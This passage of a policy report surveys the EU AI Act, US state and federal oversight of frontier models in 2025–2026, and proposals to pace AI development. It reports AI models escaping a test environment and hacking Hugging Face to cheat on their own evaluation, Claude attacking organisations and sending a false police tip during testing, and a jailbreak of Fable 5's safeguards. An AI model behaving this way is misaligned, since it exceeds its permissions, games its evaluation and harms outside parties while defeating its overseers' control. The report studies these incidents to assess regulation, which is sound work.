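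A court usually finds that a harm exists and rules on it in the same judgment, so there is no separate decision lag. For the copyright cases, this report measures the recognition lag from the date of the lawsuit because the copying began earlier, often in private. Measuring from ChatGPT's release would add 13 months to the lag in the Times case.

Cohen-Sasson's study of lawsuits written with AI appeared in May 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. It came from a university and used existing court records.

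## The European Union's AI Act, 2021–2026

The European Union was writing a new law for AI, the AI Act, while American judges were applying old statutes to it. The Act covers any company that supplies AI systems in the EU's 27 member states, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text.

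The proposal dealt with AI systems built for a specific purpose, such as marking exams or choosing job applicants. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that it did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, during the negotiations. Parliament added rules for general-purpose models to its version in June 2023. Negotiators were still fighting over rules for the most capable models in the last weeks before they reached a deal that December.

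| Date | Stage | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, through a waiting list |
| November 2022 | Negotiations under way | GPT-3.5, in the new ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering |
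| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Claude Opus 4; GPT-5 followed five days later |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties; labelling rules apply | OpenAI's Sol |

More than five years passed between the Act's proposal and the first day the Commission could fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Risk tiers and technical standards

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Next are high-risk uses, where a bad system could deprive somebody of a job or a loan, or put them in danger. Chatbots and deepfakes are in the third level, where the main rule is that people must know they are dealing with AI. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face no new duties. Fines can reach 7% of a company's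 worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3% for other breaches, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company must manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias, make sure a person can overrule the software, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such duties into technical standards with concrete tests, and regulators will presume that a company meeting an official standard complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to devise its own tests and hope that its national authority accepts them.

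### The computing threshold and the code of practice

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model may pose a "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The Act presumes a systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. Engineers commonly estimate the number as

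training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the same training would exceed it. The threshold is not final, because a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

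The practical details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers can sign the code or comply in some other way. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared that July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

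The technical standards for high-risk systems were delayed much longer. The Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by the end of April 2025, but by October they were aiming for the end of 2026. The code was probably easier to finish because it concerned a few dozen developers and has less legal force. Signing it does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

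### Which parts aged badly

The list of high-risk uses has aged fairly well. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whichever model it runs on, so a better model does not make the rule obsolete.

The computing threshold has held up less well. When negotiators reached their deal, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it; Tech Jack Solutions put the number at more than 30 in 2026. Covering too many models mainly creates extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous one would be worse, and this has become more likely because the threshold doesn't count the computation models use while answering.

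The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six.

| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Delegated act |
| High-risk uses within the areas already listed | Delegated act |
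| Code of practice | Experts revise it and the Commission assesses it |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies revise them |
| New high-risk areas, new bans, exemptions and starting dates | New law |

In 2023 Parliament wanted to let the Commission add new high-risk areas by delegated act. An article on Verfassungsblog supported this as a way to keep up with the technology, but conceded that it would reduce democratic legitimacy somewhat. Parliament and the Council can object to delegated acts, which limits this loss. Even so, the final Act lets only legislators add new areas.

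### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Act's first major revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force. The revision became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the timing as "the very last minute". By then, companies had spent eight months preparing for the deadline without knowing whether it would still apply.

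The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
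| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Officially, the high-risk duties were postponed because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Commission was responsible for part of that guidance. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

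Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up their national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Some of the others may have chosen an authority without reporting it, but companies there could not count on having a regulator to ask.

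The Omnibus also softened some duties permanently. Companies now have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028. But the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces much of the Act, gained the power to inspect company premises and impose daily penalties when it supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

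The postponement will affect some systems long after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would have applied from its launch under the original timetable. Many exemptions may not last because companies update AI software often, but the rule gives them a reason to delay major redesigns. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

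### Correction or retreat?

FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, presents the delay as time to get the standards, guidelines and authorities in place before enforcement begins. There is a good case for this reading, because without the delay the recruitment company would have had to meet an undefined standard of accuracy, perhaps in a country with no working regulator. A legal duty achieves little when nobody is equipped to enforce it, as happened with Britain's 1802 factory law.

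The delay was also selective, as it did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. This suggests that the EU was not simply giving in to the largest American developers, since those powers would then have been the obvious ones to postpone.

The other reading is that the EU retreated under pressure from industry and the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies. The Commission proposed the postponement in November.

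The order of events does not prove that pressure caused the delay, since the standards really were late. But late standards cannot explain why the EU weakened the staff training duty or simplified the registration of some AI systems. Lobbying for lighter rules is a more plausible explanation, although small companies also had genuine complaints about paperwork. Governments also caused part of the problem. They missed their own deadline for setting up authorities, then accepted the lack of authorities as a reason to postpone the law.

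The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for high-risk uses. The final law fixed the date for those uses at December 2027, which makes it easier for companies to plan but does not help get the standards finished on time. A flexible date could have brought the duties in sooner if the standards were finished early.

During the 16-month postponement for high-risk uses, the length of tasks that AI can handle would grow about 13-fold at METR's faster doubling time. The law will still cover recruitment software, but a test designed for a program that ranks CVs may not suit an AI agent that interviews applicants and chooses one.

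### An office with 71 enforcers

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. By June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

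Many of these people promote innovation or work on international policy. The two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models had 71 staff between them when enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. The non-profit Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people work on general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Headcount is only a rough guide to what the AI Office can do. Poland's securities commission did well in the 1990s partly because it had few brokers and funds to watch, and the AI Office likewise has only a few frontier developers to supervise. But it has to assess systems that even their developers do not fully understand, and it competes with those developers for staff.

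### The first test of the Act

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic also reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

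Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Either way, the Commission depended on the company for its information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models. Legislators had postponed most of the high-risk duties less than two months earlier.

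In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation but was preparing to do so that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

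Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, which only a new law could remove. The Act mostly regulates AI that companies put on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. The exemption made sense when the main danger came from products in customers' hands, but it makes less sense for a model that can attack another company before its developer has released it.

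Even where the Act clearly applies, its most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including claims about computing power and test results. Requesting information is a reasonable first step, but a company cannot report a danger it has missed.

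### Two years to enforce one part, more than three for another

| Lag | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | November 2022, ChatGPT, to June 2023, Parliament's position: 7 months | Complete by the April 2021 proposal; start unclear |
| Decision | June 2023 to August 2024, Act in force: 14 months | April 2021 to August 2024: 3 years 3 months |
| Enforcement | August 2024 to August 2026, AI Office's powers begin: 2 years | August 2024 to December 2027 at the earliest: 3 years 4 months |
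| Correction | July 2026, Hugging Face attack exposes doubts about the research exemption: open | April 2025, standards miss their deadline, to July 2026, new dates: 15 months |

The recognition lag for general-purpose models is approximate, because ChatGPT's release was not itself a harm. EU legislators, unlike those who regulated Britain's mills, were trying to act before the worst harms occurred. They also planned much of the enforcement lag to give companies time to adapt.

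The ban on sexual images without consent began to apply just over four months after the Omnibus entered into force. The harm was familiar, and the ban did not have to wait for a technical standard. Recruitment software still needs a standard before December 2027. If the standard is late again, Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law to move the date. If that law took as long as the Omnibus, the Commission would need to propose it by about April 2027.

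## Oversight of frontier models in the United States, 2025–2026

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. State legislatures wrote their own rules, the White House asked developers to cooperate, and the Commerce Department used an export law to take two models off the market for 19 days. Developers also began inviting outside evaluators into their offices.

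### State laws and federal attempts to override them

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

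New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

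Both laws depend on what developers report about themselves. Illinois will soon go further and require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

Republicans in Washington tried to block state AI laws before Congress had a replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the laws in California and New York survived.

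The best argument for overriding the states is that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This argument has some force for AI in general, but less for frontier models, because New York had largely copied California's rules. Banning state rules without passing a federal law would have left developers with no legal duty to report incidents to any American official.

### The June executive order

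In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the administration became more cautious. The president planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

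The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

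*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is fairly favourable to the order because a compulsory system would also need a government test that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Such a test could shorten the recognition lag considerably. But the order's test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon might pass it easily.

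Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished in early August and did not publish it. By then the government had restricted three models.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
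| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for some American organisations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on a Friday and gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer (2026) reports. The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from all of them.

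Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

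Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the code from the Amazon report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, most of which other researchers could test. The government published no evidence for its side.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. DW reports that he kept the option of reimposing them.

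### Does using a model count as exporting it?

American law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department normally consults the public before making a new rule, but it can skip this step by sending one company a private "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

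Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that access to the model counts as an export under the law. A user sends Fable a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Under the department's rules, an export inside the country is a release that reveals the technology, and cloud computing has been treated as a service that needs no licence.

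The department could reply that a model's answers reveal the technology, since a foreign laboratory can ask millions of questions and train its own model on the results. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt a program's machine-readable version, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions also applied to Canadians and Germans.

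Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible, at least for specific answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. He also points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered people who use a model over the internet.

The courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), but the department lifted the controls a week later. Export decisions are also unusually hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies.

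### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, and the model came out the next day.

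Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article. He had made the case in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best models.

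This criticism does not come only from the president's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to much of the administration's technology policy, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that a government able to delay a company's revenue could demand that the company change what its models are allowed to tell people.

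The description is almost literally true for Anthropic, because an "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement. The evidence that it also fits OpenAI is circumstantial but strong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company accepted it two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

"Licensing" may be too favourable a term for this arrangement. An applicant for a licence to fly a plane or sell a medicine can read the requirements, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. Developers of frontier models got the restriction without any of these protections. Just Security argues that a compulsory approval scheme without a statute would quickly fail in court, which may explain why the administration preferred requests and private letters.

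Conner's case is weaker as a description of a lasting system. It rests mainly on two episodes in the same month, when officials were reacting to a sudden jump in models' hacking ability and had not yet finished their framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have kept approving releases since then. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework.

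### What the speed cost

The US government acted three days after Fable 5 came out, while the European Commission was still waiting for its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. Acting this quickly is reasonable to defend because a mistaken suspension deprives customers of a useful tool for only a few weeks, whereas an attacker might use a model mistakenly left available to do longer-lasting damage to a hospital or a power grid.

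Developers could not have prepared for a standard that the government had never stated. Anthropic had let American and British officials examine Fable 5 before its release, but CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, points out that passing this review did not protect it. If early testing offers no protection, companies have less reason to volunteer for it.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic was already suing the government over its supply-chain designation, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the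 department could have answered suspicions of favouritism by publishing the threat it was worried about and the steps that would resolve it.

Oversight can be fast without being secret. Five weeks after the flash crash, American regulators introduced trading halts with a published threshold that was the same for every company covered. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power over AI models that would require written findings, strict time limits and review by a judge.

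Such a law could let the Commerce Department suspend a model immediately but require it to give its reasons within three days and get a judge's approval within 14. Under those rules, Fable would still have gone offline on 12 June, but the department would have had to give its reasons by 15 June and get a judge's approval by 26 June, when it was still negotiating with Anthropic in private.

### Regulatory debt

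Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for the burden that builds up when a government keeps applying old laws to new technology instead of writing suitable ones. They adapt it from "technical debt," programmers' term for shortcuts that get a product out on time but make every later change harder.

The order against Anthropic was issued under export law, which sorts people by nationality because Congress wrote it to keep technology away from foreign powers. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards, but not American criminals. American hackers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that checked passports could have obeyed the order and let them keep using Fable.

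Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. They are sceptical of an alternative that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in summer 2026. He suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises it. An AI version would have no statute to enforce and no agency to supervise it.

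They are right that a self-regulator needs public backing, but their own remedy would probably take years. Although the Dodd-Frank Act mostly gave new powers to existing agencies, its last rules on swap dealers took effect eleven years later. Programmers accept some technical debt to release a useful product sooner, and an imperfect emergency order may be worthwhile for the same reason. Congress could then replace the export letter with a narrow law on dangerous models before it settles competition and privacy.

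### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department for testing AI models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre tests models before release only if developers agree. It cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated since 2024, and other companies joined in May 2026. The June order does not mention the centre by name and has the National Security Agency decide which models are dangerous.

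CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that its director resigned in July after three months and that the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

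Closer ties between CAISI and the White House could speed up decisions, since test results would go straight to the people who negotiate with developers. But those ties could also make it harder for CAISI to report unwelcome findings. Poland's securities commission was able to defy the finance ministry because it was independent and had its own legal powers. CAISI has no such powers, and its independence is now in doubt.

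The dispute over Fable shows the difference between testing a model and being able to act on the result. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both versions extremely strong. The centre belongs to the department that ordered the withdrawal, but the department has not published any test that justified its order.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

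Private organisations now have some information that the government does not. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

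OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR had already reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

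Embedded evaluators can shorten the recognition lag because they work where new dangers first appear. Both state laws and the June order focus mainly on models that developers have released or are about to release, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing.

METR has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot refuse to let the examiner in. METR needs the developer's agreement to visit, and if it publishes a warning, the developer decides whether to act on it. Careless developers are the least likely to invite outside evaluators. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argued that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. He called for compulsory incident reporting and power to investigate serious cases.

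### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company changed its practice within weeks, faster than any American regulator could have acted, and it is doubtful whether any regulator had the power to order the pause. The state laws mainly require reports and published plans, and an export control on foreign users would not have stopped OpenAI from training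 a model.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A developer that pauses alone loses time to its competitors, the same problem British mill owners faced. This is one reason some company leaders want the law to impose waiting periods on all developers.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some government agencies' sites. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

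The recognition lag was therefore about two months. The police had the tip from the start but could not have known that an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic's records could show that, and nobody at the company noticed in time.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The precaution is sensible, but it is a company policy that Anthropic can reverse. No public body has made a binding rule in response, so the decision lag continues, and enforcement and correction cannot begin.

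California's reporting law would probably not have helped. Its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, and a false tip in a spam folder is none of these. Even if the law had covered the tip, its 15-day deadline would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it would not have shortened the two months before that. A requirement to check regularly which websites a model had contacted during a test might have revealed the tip within days.

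| Lag | California's SB 53 | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | November 2022, ChatGPT, to June 2025, expert report: 2 years 7 months | 9 to 12 June 2026: 3 days | July to about September 2026: 2 months, by the company |
| Decision | June to September 2025: 3 months | Same day | No public rule by December 2026 |
| Enforcement | September 2025 to January 2026: 3 months | 90 minutes | Not begun |
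| Correction | State review of the law's definitions due every year from January 2027 | 12 to 30 June 2026: 18 days | Not begun |

The starting date for SB 53 is a rough marker, as it was for the EU's rules. The three-day figure for Fable is based on the assumption that the government had found a real danger. If Anthropic's tests were right, older models already posed the harm that officials had recognised, and the order removed the newest model but left the older ones available.

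## Proposals to slow AI development until oversight is ready

An institution that takes two years to respond to a new technology will keep up better if it responds faster or if the technology changes more slowly. If a capability doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in those two years. Cutting the response time to one year reduces that growth to fourfold, and so does lengthening the doubling time to a year. In 2026, employees and leaders of the largest AI companies proposed slowing the technology, an approach they call "pacing".

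### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). One was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are meant for use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

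The letter therefore does not start a slowdown or settle who could order one. Its main value would be to shorten later delays in deciding on a slowdown and enforcing it. A government can slow AI development quickly only if somebody has already worked out how to measure progress and check that companies are complying. In the pandemic, Congress passed a law within days, but states took weeks to pay because nobody had fixed their computer systems beforehand. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without such groundwork, governments may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

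OpenAI endorsed the letter but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

### Amodei's waiting period

By September Amodei thought that point had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of research on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

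On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes its five rules, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or a training run. Capability thresholds would stop models whose safety had not improved to match their abilities.

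The remaining rule is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's waiting period starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

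A fixed wait matters more as progress accelerates. Suppose a capability's first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If every doubling needs a new model, and each wait delays the next doubling by its full length, the wait makes up a growing share of the time between doublings.

| Wait after each new model | Growth in 3 years | Growth in 3½ years |
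|---|---|---|
| None | about 28 times | about 150 times |
| 14 days | about 20 times | about 60 times |
| 60 days | about 10 times | about 19 times |
| 90 days | about 8 times | about 13 times |

A 90-day wait lengthens the first interval by a quarter, but it more than doubles any interval that would otherwise last less than 90 days. It also prevents the intervals from shrinking towards zero. The table exaggerates the benefit, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait.

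The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day pledge, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to become critical. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the recommended two to three months would add 12 to 18 months.

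### Perplexity and OpenAI's capability limits

A rule about "significantly more capable" models needs some way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of each actual word)

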